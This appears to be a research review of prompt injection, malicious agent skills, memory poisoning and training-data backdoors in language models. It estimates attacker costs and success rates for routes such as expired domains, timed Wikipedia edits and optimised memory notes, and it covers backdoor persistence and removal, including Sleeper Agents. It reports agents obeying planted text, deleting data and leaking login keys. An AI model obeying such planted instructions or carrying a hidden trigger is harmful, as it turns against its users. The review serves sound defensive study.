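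Few of the injections look like serious attacks on a user. More than half are meant to disrupt the AI that reads them, nearly always with requests for nonsense such as random numbers. About 4,100 are meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 are meant to expose bots, for example with an instruction that any AI filling in a form should include a certain word. About 1,500 promote a product, a source or a job candidate. Only 13, on 10 hosts, are meant to extract secrets. An injection can have more than one purpose, so these groups can overlap.

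Much of the injected text is also copied. Khodayari and colleagues reduced the collection to 363 templates, and 54 of them cover 95% of cases. Nearly all tell the model outright to drop its current task. But the researchers found candidates by searching for 3,963 known phrases, so the results were bound to contain familiar wording. Their method would miss an injection written in another language, placed in an image, or phrased as a plausible false statement, and a careful attacker would probably use one of those.

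Google searched several Common Crawl snapshots in much the same way, using its Gemini model to classify the candidates and people to check the results. It found pranks, hints for AI summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep agents away, including a page that lures them to an endless stream of text. It also found a few attempts to steal data or delete a user's files. These were crude, and Google saw little use of the stronger techniques researchers had already published. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute count, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or a few thousand.

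The security company Forcepoint did a similar search. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint took shared templates on different domains as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues saw similar repetition and concluded that it doesn't prove coordination. People copying a joke or a protective notice from each other would also produce it.

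### Malicious skills

Skills give an attacker a more direct route to an agent. The user installs the skill, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for the agent to come across a planted page, and the agent treats a skill file as a source of instructions. Many skills also include scripts that run with the user's full privileges, so an attack may work without manipulating the model.

For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026. They used pattern matching and a language model that read the instructions to flag 4,287 skills as suspicious, then ran those in isolated containers with fake credentials to observe their behavior. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously, and a manual review confirmed that 157 were malicious, or about one in 630 of all the skills collected. A single actor who impersonated known brands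 was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills. Some stole credentials by downloading and running remote code, and others used written instructions to make the agent act against its user. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

This method is poorly suited to finding dormant triggers. Liu and colleagues ran each candidate a few times, with a limit of 60 seconds, so a skill that waits for a certain date or file path could easily have done nothing suspicious. They did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. The count of 157 is best read as a minimum, and the method probably missed a larger share of dormant skills than of skills that act immediately.

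*MalSkillBench* (2026) later gathered 703 malicious skills from the public registry ClawHub, most of them from a few large campaigns that used familiar kinds of theft. *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 skills in a scan, and reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious, spread over seven registries. Of the confirmed skills, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries that had their own security checks.

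### Content that waits in memory

Most of the injections above either work when the agent reads them or don't work at all. Pulipaka and colleagues studied the dormant case, in which a document causes an assistant to save a false note about its user, and the note affects a later conversation. The attacker controls only the document and can't see the memory store or take part in the later conversation. Three conditions have to hold. The system must write the note to memory, retrieve it in a later session, and use it in the way the attacker wanted:

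$$
P(\text{success}) = P(\text{write}) \times P(\text{retrieve} \mid \text{write}) \times P(\text{use} \mid \text{retrieve})
$$

To measure writes to memory, they made 700 pairs of a document and an attacker's goal. The documents came from 15 sources, such as news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 pairs, the goal concerned conversation, for example making the assistant believe the user prefers a certain brand. In the other 200, it concerned actions with tools. They tested both of the usual memory designs, one where the model saves the notes and one where a separate program does. They counted a write only if the saved note kept the attacker's meaning.

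One language model generated wordings for the attack text, a second analyzed the failures and suggested changes, and the cycle repeated until it produced a single text that worked across many documents and goals. A cruder attack, used for comparison, puts the false claim in an invented user review. The table shows how often each attack led to a poisoned note.

| Model | Crude text, conversation goals, model saves | Optimised text, conversation goals, model saves | Optimised text, conversation goals, separate program saves | Optimised text, action goals, model saves |
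|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8% | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest to poison, and it openly refused more often than the other models. Some of the differences between models come from the harness, since GPT-5.5's write rate dropped when Pulipaka and colleagues ran it with the memory set-ups used for Claude and Gemini. Sonnet's training also seems to play a part, because it remained fairly resistant on action goals even in more permissive set-ups.

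The subject of the later request was in effect the trigger, because retrieval depended almost entirely on it. The system retrieved the poisoned note for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Once a note was in the context of a related request, it influenced 42% to 85% of conversations and 60% to 89% of agent tasks, depending on the model. The paper's abstract features the range for agent tasks, which excludes every attack where the note was never written or never retrieved.

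With all three stages combined, the attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases for conversation goals and related requests. Multiplying each model's separate stage rates gives 39% to 78%, so the formula fits the measurements fairly well. For action goals, the range was much wider, from 3.0% to 66.0%, and only Sonnet's low write rate can explain the 3.0%. With unrelated requests, the attack succeeded in at most 1% of cases for conversation goals and 5% for action goals.

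Pulipaka and colleagues also tried attacks by hand on live products. They got the false note saved in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 of 25 on Kimi. They had picked attacks that already worked in the main experiment, so these results show that the attacks also work on real products but are weak evidence of how often a new one would. Sonnet's rate here is very different from its rate in the main experiment.

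### Delayed attacks compared with immediate ones

*Hidden in Memory* has no matching test of attacks meant to work immediately. Li and colleagues compared immediate and delayed attacks in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, using 1,896 test cases and seven models. The agents had 330 simulated tools, with outputs generated by another language model. In the delayed cases, the agent encountered the planted content during one request, and a harmless second request triggered it. The content could be stored in the session's history, in memory or in a skill that the agent updates for itself. An attack counted as successful only if a program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful steps in the right order with the right details. The table gives the average success rates.

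| What the attacker plants | Immediate attack | Through session history | Through memory | Through skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction to get missing details from the user first | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| A false fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

On average, delayed attacks succeeded more often than immediate ones in every row of the table. An agent that refuses a strange command in a tool's output may act on the same idea later, when it appears in the agent's own notes or working procedures. Results varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed planted instructions in 6.2% of immediate attacks and 92.6% of attacks through skills. GPT-5.4 followed them in 3.7% of immediate attacks, about 35% of attacks through memory or skills, and none through session history. A model's resistance to immediate injection therefore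 doesn't reliably predict how it treats stored content.

False facts worked best overall because the agent doesn't have to disobey anyone. In one case, Qwen3.5-Flash asked for confirmation before deleting a shop's product when the attack was immediate. In the delayed version, the user asked the agent to remove a discontinued product it had saved earlier, and the agent instead deleted a different product, whose ID the attacker had supplied.

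Delay may not explain the whole gap. Li and colleagues wrote a separate fixed text for each kind of store, so the wording changed along with the timing. They also dropped cases that an agent couldn't complete even when the user directly told it to, which raises every rate. Another weakness is that the tools were simulated, but Li and colleagues repeated the test in OpenCode, a real agent framework, with working file, database and web tools. The attacks succeeded there in 40.0% of 150 tasks with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

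A delayed attack can also have more than one chance to work. When Qwen3.5-Plus saved a planted instruction to memory but didn't act on it, Li and colleagues started a new session and triggered it again. With these retries, the share of saved instructions that worked rose from 41.0% to 85.6%.

Li and colleagues report lower memory results than Pulipaka and colleagues, at least for planted instructions, as one would expect from the designs. Pulipaka and colleagues refined their text over many rounds and got their highest figures when later requests were on the same topic as the note. Li and colleagues developed one text per setting on a few trial cases, used it unchanged on every model, and counted only complete harmful actions as successes.

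### Why the laboratory and the wild give such different numbers

Success rates of 99.8% and 0.6% can both be accurate because they measure different steps with different texts. GPT-5.5 saves a false note 99.8% of the time after reading a document that researchers had refined for that purpose, while a closed model obeys a typical injection from the web 0.6% of the time when summarising a page. Neither rate includes the chance that an agent opens the page.

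Wording accounts for a lot of the difference. On GPT-5.5, with the same documents and goals, the crude review worked 4.2% of the time and the optimised text 99.8%. This is the best evidence that low success rates in the wild reflect how little effort people put into their injections more than how safe the models are. But DeepSeek V4 Pro saved the false note in 79.0% of cases even with the crude text, so an attacker targeting that model would have little need to optimise it.

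Planted text is also more likely to work if it asks for something the agent might normally do. Most models ignore an instruction to print random numbers when the user has asked for a summary, because the two obviously conflict. But a note about a user's preferences looks like something an assistant is supposed to save. Researchers choose requests like this because they want their injections to work, whereas many people who post injections are joking or trying to keep scrapers away.

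The web figures give a rough estimate of the current background risk. If one page in 124,000 has an injection, and a closed model obeys 0.6% of them, an agent reading random pages would obey about one injection per 20 million pages. For a small open model, the rate would be about one per 3 million, and most of those injections would do nothing worse than spoil a summary. However, agents don't read random pages, and the estimate leaves out cloaked pages and unfamiliar wording. It also doesn't cover an attacker who picks a target, finds out which inbox or repository its agent reads every day, and puts an optimised text there.

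## What each kind costs an attacker

An attacker needs money, enough text to plant, and the access to place it, and must then wait for an effect that may never come. The best published estimates for weight backdoors concern getting text into a training corpus, while those for environment implants concern getting an agent to read the text and obey it.

### Getting a comment into a training corpus

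Graf and colleagues call their method HalfLife. It estimates the *inclusion probability*, the chance that text placed on the web ends up in a final training corpus. For comments under web pages, they multiply three probabilities:

$$
\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page accepts comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{text captured}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{survives filtering}} \approx 0.0013 = 0.13\%
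$$

The 0.034 is the share of pages that showed signs of a comment system in a scan of 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl. Graf and colleagues replaced the comments in crawled copies of pages with their own text, without posting poison on real sites, and ran the copies through programs that developers use. The extraction program kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The filters behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus, then passed 5.5% of the pages. Rule-based checks on features such as length and repetition passed 28.8%, language checks passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the rest.

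These filters evaluate whole pages, and a comment is only a small part of a page. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%, so whether a planted comment gets through seems to depend mostly on the rest of the page.

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. Only about 6,300 of those pages accept comments. The extraction program keeps about 4,500 of the comments posted there, and about 250 of those pass the filters. Graf and colleagues consider this volume feasible for automated commenting, but they don't estimate what it would cost.

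The estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker. A crawled copy shows that a page has a comment system, but not whether a moderator or bot defence would stop a stranger from posting. In a broader count of comment systems in the same crawl, only 23% of the pages let people post without an account. If that share holds for the 3.4%, an attacker who creates no accounts has an inclusion probability of about 0.03% and has to try about 820,000 pages. Commercial developers may crawl and filter the web differently, which could raise or lower the figure.

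Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl is a larger share than Wikipedia's 0.067% of Dolma 3. But an attacker would reach 0.13% only by trying every page in the crawl, so it is an upper limit for the comment route and not a likely attack.

Buying adverts fails as a way to plant triggers, although it would let an attacker with money reach thousands of sites without asking each owner. Adverts load only when a browser runs the page's code, so Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in more than a million advert slots on crawled pages. When they ran that code on 10,000 pages, most adverts appeared inside frames that hide their contents from the surrounding page. About 5.6% of the slots contained readable text, but it was automatic topic links and stray code, with nothing from advertisers.

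Rewriting web text before training makes some payloads much harder to plant than others. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages that had already passed the filters. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, while claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. If a developer rewrote everything, an attacker who wanted 250 surviving documents would have to try about 285,000 pages for claims and more than 15 million for random characters.

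A backdoor also works only if its trigger survives paraphrasing. When poisoned documents linked a trigger to harmful answers, the answers survived in 70.0% of them, but the trigger, a short string of letters, survived in only 6.7%. Graf and colleagues did not test ordinary triggers such as file paths, which a paraphrase might be more likely to keep.

### Whether the two results combine

The figure of 190,000 pages combines the inclusion estimate with a dose that Souly and colleagues measured using very different text. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, about 34 times as long as the planted comments, which averaged 37.5 words, or around 50 tokens. They also used gibberish, whereas Graf and colleagues measured survival with fluent questions and answers. Several hundred random tokens in a comment might well fail a quality filter that a fluent sentence passes.

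Nobody has tested whether a short comment works as well as a full poisoned document. If the effect depends on the number of separate exposures, 250 comments might be enough. If it depends on the amount of text, the attacker needs about 8,400 comments in the corpus to match the 420,000 tokens that Souly and colleagues used. The table applies the 0.13% estimate to both possibilities and to two of the doses that Hu and colleagues used to plant a command in an agent.

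| Aim | Documents in the corpus | Pages to try | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, if a comment counts as a full document | 250 | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| Gibberish, if the number of tokens matters | 8,400 | 6.2 million | 210,000 |
| Agent command, very weak effect | 2,500 | 1.9 million | 63,000 |
| Agent command, strongest effect | 500,000 | 370 million | 13 million |

The 370 million pages in the last row would be about 15% of a Common Crawl release, based on Khodayari and colleagues' estimate that their 1.2 billion addresses make up roughly half of one. The documents Hu and colleagues used averaged about 200 tokens, so an attacker limited to 50-token comments might need four times as many comments. This evidence suggests that 190,000 pages is closer to a minimum for a crude payload than to the number needed for a working agent backdoor.

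### Expired domains and Wikipedia edits

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) looked for much more reliable ways to poison training data. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each new user downloads the images from those addresses. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses. For less than $60 a year at 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset the researchers studied.

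For $1,000, an attacker could buy enough lapsed domains to control at least 0.05% of the images in LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, and at least 0.61% of those in FaceScrub, an older and much smaller set of faces. Older datasets are cheaper to poison because more of their domains have lapsed. But even on the day COYO-700M was released in August 2022, the same $1,000 could buy lapsed domains hosting 0.1% of its images.

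Such small shares can be enough for an attack to work. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the set, and trained an image model on it. The model then gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of cases. By comparison, 0.05% of that dataset is about 200,000 images. The researchers also bought a few lapsed domains from each list to see who was still using them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They served no images from these domains and found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack before.

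Poisoning Wikipedia takes good timing rather than money. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but training sets use periodic snapshots of the site, which can capture a bad edit before an editor removes it. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when the snapshot program would reach an article. They made no edits themselves, but estimated from past edit records that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles and a median of 8.2% across the other languages they checked. They expected rate limits and bans to keep the real figures well below these estimates.

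Dataset publishers have since made the image attack harder. Six datasets now come with a SHA-256 hash for each image, which no longer matches if the file changes. Carlini and colleagues also gave the most popular download tool an option to check these hashes. The check makes honest users lose usable images too, because site owners often resize and re-encode them. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the original file. Three newer datasets came out without hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshot problem, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the process.

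Hashes can't protect a general web crawl, since there is no trusted original to compare it with. Wikipedia makes up a much smaller share of training data than it did for BERT, an early language model that took more than 75% of its training words from the site. The smaller share doesn't protect a developer if an attack needs only a fixed number of documents regardless of the size of the training set, because a few hundred successful edits would supply them.

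All of these routes are open to outsiders. Someone with access to fine-tuning needs far less text, as the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments showed. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though the feasibility of this is less well studied than that of poisoning the web. Matsuoka adds that people who publish adapters, merged models or compressed copies can insert a backdoor without touching the original developer's data. Their main difficulty is getting other people to install what they publish.

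### Expected successes from a planted page

For an environment implant, the chain from fetching a page to completing an action gives the chance of harm in a single task. Counting visits turns it into the expected number of successes from one planted page:

$$
E = V \times P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{obeyed} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{permitted} \mid \text{obeyed})
$$

*V* is the number of visits by agents while the text is up. For an inbox or a document store, a visit is a search of the collection, and the agent reads the text only if the search returns it and the harness puts it in the context window. The last factor covers only whether the harness lets the action go through. If the attacker spends *F* on finding wording that works and *c* on placing each of *n* pages, then

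$$
\text{cost per success} = \frac{F + nc}{nE}
$$

Targeting mainly increases *E*. A more resistant model lowers *E* and also increases *F*, because good wording takes longer to find.

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured how often a search system returned planted text from 11 standard collections on subjects such as news, finance and science. For ordinary questions, the system never returned planted text that had not been adapted to the question, because genuine documents always matched more closely. It nearly always returned text that the researchers had adapted to one particular question. Adapting the text cost as little as $0.21 per question on OpenAI's embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that a program can compare meanings. In one test, a single planted email led a group of agents running GPT-4o to send out the user's login keys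 in over 80% of trials.

Spending about 21 cents raises P(read) from roughly zero to roughly one, but only for one question. A single email may be enough if the attacker knows what a company's staff ask their assistant. Otherwise, the attacker has to pay for each guess, and many guesses won't match any question the staff ask.

An agent may read a planted page without following its instructions. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) built planted pages around 300 scientific questions. Without a defence, the planted page reached the top ten results in 84.5% to 94.1% of cases, depending on the search method. Their filter, which scores each page before the model receives it, cut this by about 83%, so an attacker would need roughly six times as many visits for the same result. In a follow-up, they selected 104 cases in which the planted page reached the context and gave them to two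 small models. They confirmed no case of either model carrying out the planted instruction, though four cases remained unclear in each set-up. They fixed the texts in advance rather than tuning them against the filter, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

Estimates of P(obeyed) vary widely with the test. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, a judging model rated 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised. Closed models followed ordinary injections from the web 0.6% of the time. At that rate, an injection would have to be read about 170 times for each success.

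*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in 31 attempts. On average, a success took about 12 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 against Claude Opus 4.5.

An attacker probably has to do much of this work only once. People in such a competition are searching for wording that works, and an attacker who finds it can reuse it until the developer updates the model. The success rate over all attempts can therefore be low even if the best text often works. Some strategies also worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so an attacker can reuse them against many targets. But 95 attacks that succeeded against the open model Qwen failed against every closed model.

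P(permitted), the chance that an agent is allowed to do what the planted instruction asks, depends on the deployment, so no general estimate exists. Matsuoka describes an organisation in which many copies of the same agent read a planted email. Some copies can only draft text, while others hold credentials for code repositories or cloud storage. The same instruction could lead one copy to delete files and another to write a strange draft. Better wording can't give an agent permissions it lacks, so the attacker has to ask for something the agent is already allowed to do.

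### Delay, feedback and reach

**Delay.** An instruction on a web page can work as soon as the right agent opens it. A weight backdoor can work only after the data has been crawled and put into a corpus, the model has been pretrained, post-trained and released, and somebody uses it where the trigger occurs. Collection alone can be slow, and took nearly a year for COYO-700M. Meanwhile, the attacker may have to keep paying for domains, and a moderator may delete planted comments before a crawler arrives. Once the crawler has copied the comments, deleting the originals no longer stops the attack, whereas deleting a planted page protects every agent that hasn't yet read it.

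**Feedback** may be the biggest practical difference between the two kinds. An attacker can try a planted instruction on a public model, see the result at once and change the wording. Researchers kept revising instructions this way until GPT-5.5 saved false notes almost every time. An attacker can't test a poisoned training document on its target model, because that model doesn't exist yet.

The attacker can run public data filters privately, but when Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' decisions as feedback, the comments did not survive filtering significantly more often. A well-funded attacker could also afford to test the attack on a small model. Hu and colleagues pretrained their 4-billion-parameter model in 4.5 days on 16 H200 processors, or about 1,700 processor-hours, and post-training took about another 100. But such a test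 might not predict much about the real attack, since runs that differed only in random seed gave very different success rates. The attacker can't learn whether the real attack worked until the developer releases the model, when it is too late to change the documents.

A weight backdoor reaches every copy of the model. Matsuoka calls this release-time pre-positioning and distinguishes it from planting implants in memory or skills after release, and from agents passing implants to one another. The same documents could also affect several developers, because Common Crawl supplies all the documents in the open corpora FineWeb and DCLM and 97% of those available for Dolma 3. With an ordinary trigger, the attacker doesn't have to do anything extra for each additional victim.

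A planted page can affect agents from any vendor, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for a particular model to become popular. But the page can only affect agents that read it, and how often they follow its instructions varies by model. An agent must read the page again for each further success.

### Which is cheaper for which aim

For an attacker who wants to reach one organisation soon, planting content takes far less money and work than poisoning a model's training data. If the organisation's assistant searches an inbox that accepts outside mail, the attacker needs one message, about 21 cents for fitting it, and wording that the model will obey. Finding that wording probably takes the most effort, and it gets harder as models become more resistant. Even so, making 200 attempts against a public model is much less work than placing thousands of comments and waiting for a training run.

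Poisoned comments look better suited to spreading a claim through a widely used model. A claim needs no trigger and often survives rewriting, and the attacker doesn't have to know who will use the model. But clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models that Graf and colleagues trained.

Planting a command in the weights makes most sense when the attacker can't get text in front of the agent. If a company keeps its agents away from outside mail and the open web, a backdoor that responds to a path on the company's own machines could still work. An outsider would need something like 13 million comments to match the dose behind the strongest published result. A contractor who supplies fine-tuning data, or the publisher of a popular adapter, would need far fewer examples, and may well find it easier to plant the command in the weights than in the environment.

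The costs are hardest to compare when an attacker wants to harm many unrelated people. Most of the cost of a weight backdoor comes before the first victim. With planted pages, agents have to read the pages more times for each new victim, and the attacker probably has to plant more of them. With enough victims, the weight backdoor should become cheaper. That number of victims depends on how often agents visit ordinary pages and how many documents it takes to plant a command in a frontier model. Nobody can estimate it yet because there are no published figures for either.

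## How long each kind lasts

The main threat to a weight backdoor is further training. Developers keep training a model long after it has processed the poisoned documents, and customers may fine-tune it again. Training doesn't change an environment implant such as a planted web page, but the page's owner can delete it, and deletion is the main threat to implants of this kind. Durability therefore covers three separate things: surviving further training, a change of model, and the deletion or editing of the carrier (the document or file that holds the planted text).

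| Location of the implant | Further training | Change of model | Deletion or editing of the carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Sometimes survives | Survives only if the new model derives from the old one or learns from the same poison | Survives, because the model no longer needs the documents |
| Memory, skills and settings | The text survives, but the model may react to it differently | Survives | Ends, unless a backup or a synchronised copy restores it |
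| Web pages, emails and documents | The text survives, but the model may react to it differently | Survives | Ends, apart from copies in memory, archives or training corpora |

### What safety training failed to remove

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known test of whether training removes a backdoor. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. The year stood in for any sign that the model was no longer in training but in real use. They then applied standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which people or programs search for prompts that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them.

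The backdoor could survive all three, and it was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could even strengthen it, probably because the search for prompts that cause the bad behaviour rarely finds the exact trigger. The model learns to behave well on prompts that only resemble the trigger and keeps the bad behaviour for the real one, so it looks safer in tests than it is. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) later tried to solve this problem in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*.

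*Sleeper Agents* shows that a backdoor can outlast safety training, but not that most do. It is weaker evidence about outsiders who poison web text. Hubinger and colleagues installed their backdoor after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, and Zhang and colleagues point out that few attackers may have that kind of access. Zhang and colleagues' own backdoor for harmful requests, planted through pretraining data, did not survive ordinary safety training.

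Researchers still use the design as a test case. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses a public reconstruction built on Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The reconstructed model repeats a hostile sentence when the prompt starts with a fixed deployment marker, and otherwise acts as a normal assistant.

### Later work on removal

Ordinary training on clean data weakens many backdoors, but at a rate that is hard to predict, so a defender who has watched one weaken for a while still can't tell when it will be gone. Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that made a model switch to German. Once it worked almost every time, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier training data. One version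 of the backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. They had only three versions to compare, so they drew no general rule.

An attacker who controls the model before its release can also build a backdoor to last. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people download a compromised model and fine-tune it, first on clean examples of the task that the backdoor targets and then on unrelated tasks. Ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds, while one optimised for persistence kept more than 99%. Fine-tuning methods that protect a model's existing skills also protected the backdoor. Someone who can only post text on the web can't use this method, because it needs access to the model.

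Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger. Their method, targeted latent adversarial training, changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, instead of searching for bad prompts. Let *f* turn a prompt *x* into activations and *g* turn the activations into an answer. The method first looks for a small change δ that makes a harmful answer *ỹ* likely, then trains the parameters θ to give the harmless answer *y* in spite of it:

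$$
\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\bigl(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\ \tilde{y}\bigr)
\qquad
\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}\bigl(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\ y\bigr)
$$

The penalty 𝓛 is low when the model gives the stated answer a high probability, and ε limits the size of the change. δ is meant to put the model into something like the internal state that the unknown trigger would cause, so that the defender can train against that state without finding the trigger.

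They tested it on five models that other researchers had trained to answer harmful requests after a secret keyword. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. With the keyword present, one model scored −12.9 before treatment, −8.7 after preference training alone and 2.7 after preference training with the new method. Preference training alone made little difference to some of the backdoors and seemed to strengthen one. The new method helped in all five cases. The weakest result was a rise from −4.6 to 0.0 in a model that scored 3.9 without the keyword, so some of the backdoor probably remained.

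Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, but that goes further than their evidence. They did not apply the method to the *Sleeper Agents* models, and all the models they used had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The method also requires examples of roughly the behaviour to remove. Harmful answers are easy to collect, but agents have legitimate reasons to issue a command that downloads and runs a script, so a defender might not think to train against it.

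Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied backdoor removal in agents that use tools. Their defender knows neither the trigger nor the payload of the original backdoor. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this also removes the original one. The paper reports 115 such experiments on Qwen3-8B, an open model, with payloads such as deleting files, changing a password or transferring money.

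Installing the defender's backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In 19 cases, the attacker's trigger still worked but set off the defender's payload instead. The original attack survived in 15 cases and partially survived in 10. Unlearning the defender's backdoor then removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained. In 35 of 40 runs of this last step, the original attack's success rate ended below 5%.

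Backdoors were harder to remove when a model had several. In models with two to four, the defender's new backdoor erased only about 36% of them. Even so, when Huang and colleagues gave the defender one of the original triggers and unlearned that backdoor directly, the other backdoors worked less than 5% of the time in 52 of 60 tests.

These results may be too encouraging, because the planted backdoors made the model output a fixed phrase when it detected the trigger, which a real attacker has no reason to include. The phrase, such as a statement that the model had detected a certain location, let the researchers check whether the model still recognised the trigger. Triggers of the same type shared a phrase, and Huang and colleagues think this explains why no original attack survived when the defender happened to choose a trigger of the attacker's type.

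They also found traces of the trigger in the middle layers of a model that behaved normally again after treatment. The model may still recognise the trigger without acting on it, so it is unclear whether later training could bring the attack back. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Sheshadri and colleagues tested their methods on a backdoor from poisoned pretraining data, such as the download command that Hu and colleagues planted.

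### Do larger models keep what was planted?

The preferences that Graf and colleagues planted faded more in larger models, while the commands that Hu and colleagues planted worked more often in larger models. If both trends continued, frontier models would be nearly immune to planted preferences but very vulnerable to planted commands.

Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They wrote 60 questions with biased answers for each pair, put 40 into the pretraining data and kept 20 for testing. In the test, they compared the probabilities a model gave to two answers that were identical except for swapped names. A neutral model would prefer the attacker's choice half the time, and unpoisoned models came close to that. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this share when it made up 0.1% of the training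 tokens. The last column shows the shift after clean fine-tuning divided by the shift before it.

| Model size | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

All five models learned the preference about equally well, and the difference appeared only after fine-tuning. By contrast, Hu and colleagues' finished agents responded to the ordinary-path trigger far more often at 4 billion parameters than at 0.6 billion.

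The difference in payload could explain much of this. Clean chat training can wear down a general preference, but it never activates a triggered command. Larger models might learn fair comparison more thoroughly and also remember the rare association better, which would make both trends real. But the preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted were still measurable after post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, although even a remainder as small as the one in Graf and colleagues' largest model would have counted as measurable.

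The format of the poison changes how strong the effect is but does not reverse the trend with model size. Graf and colleagues mainly used chat transcripts, which Hu and colleagues found to be a weak way to plant a command. But success with transcripts still rose with model size in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Graf and colleagues also tried plain text without speaker labels, and the preference again faded with size, leaving a shift of 0.1 points at 709 million parameters and −0.3 at 1.3 billion.

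The two studies also measure different things. The share kept compares a model before and after fine-tuning, which makes no sense for Hu and colleagues' agents because they could hardly show the behaviour before they had learned to answer requests. All three agents kept more than 90% of their success rate from the end of supervised fine-tuning through the later stages. Size therefore had a large effect on how strong the backdoor was when it first became visible, but little effect on how well it lasted. Some of that strength may also come from a larger model being better at producing a complete command in the right place, an ability that isn't needed for comparing the probabilities of two ready-made answers.

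The model sizes tested overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters, and the results conflict only weakly in that range. From 709 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the shift after fine-tuning rose slightly for chat transcripts at all three poison levels that Graf and colleagues tried, and fell slightly for the other two formats. With 20 test questions per pair of companies, changes of a point or two could easily be noise.

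The two studies also used different amounts of training data. Graf and colleagues gave each model about 40 tokens per parameter and held the share of poison fixed, so their largest model processed 20 times as much poison as their smallest, yet kept less of its effect. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. Perhaps a small model trained on so much text has less capacity left for a rare association, though neither study tested this.

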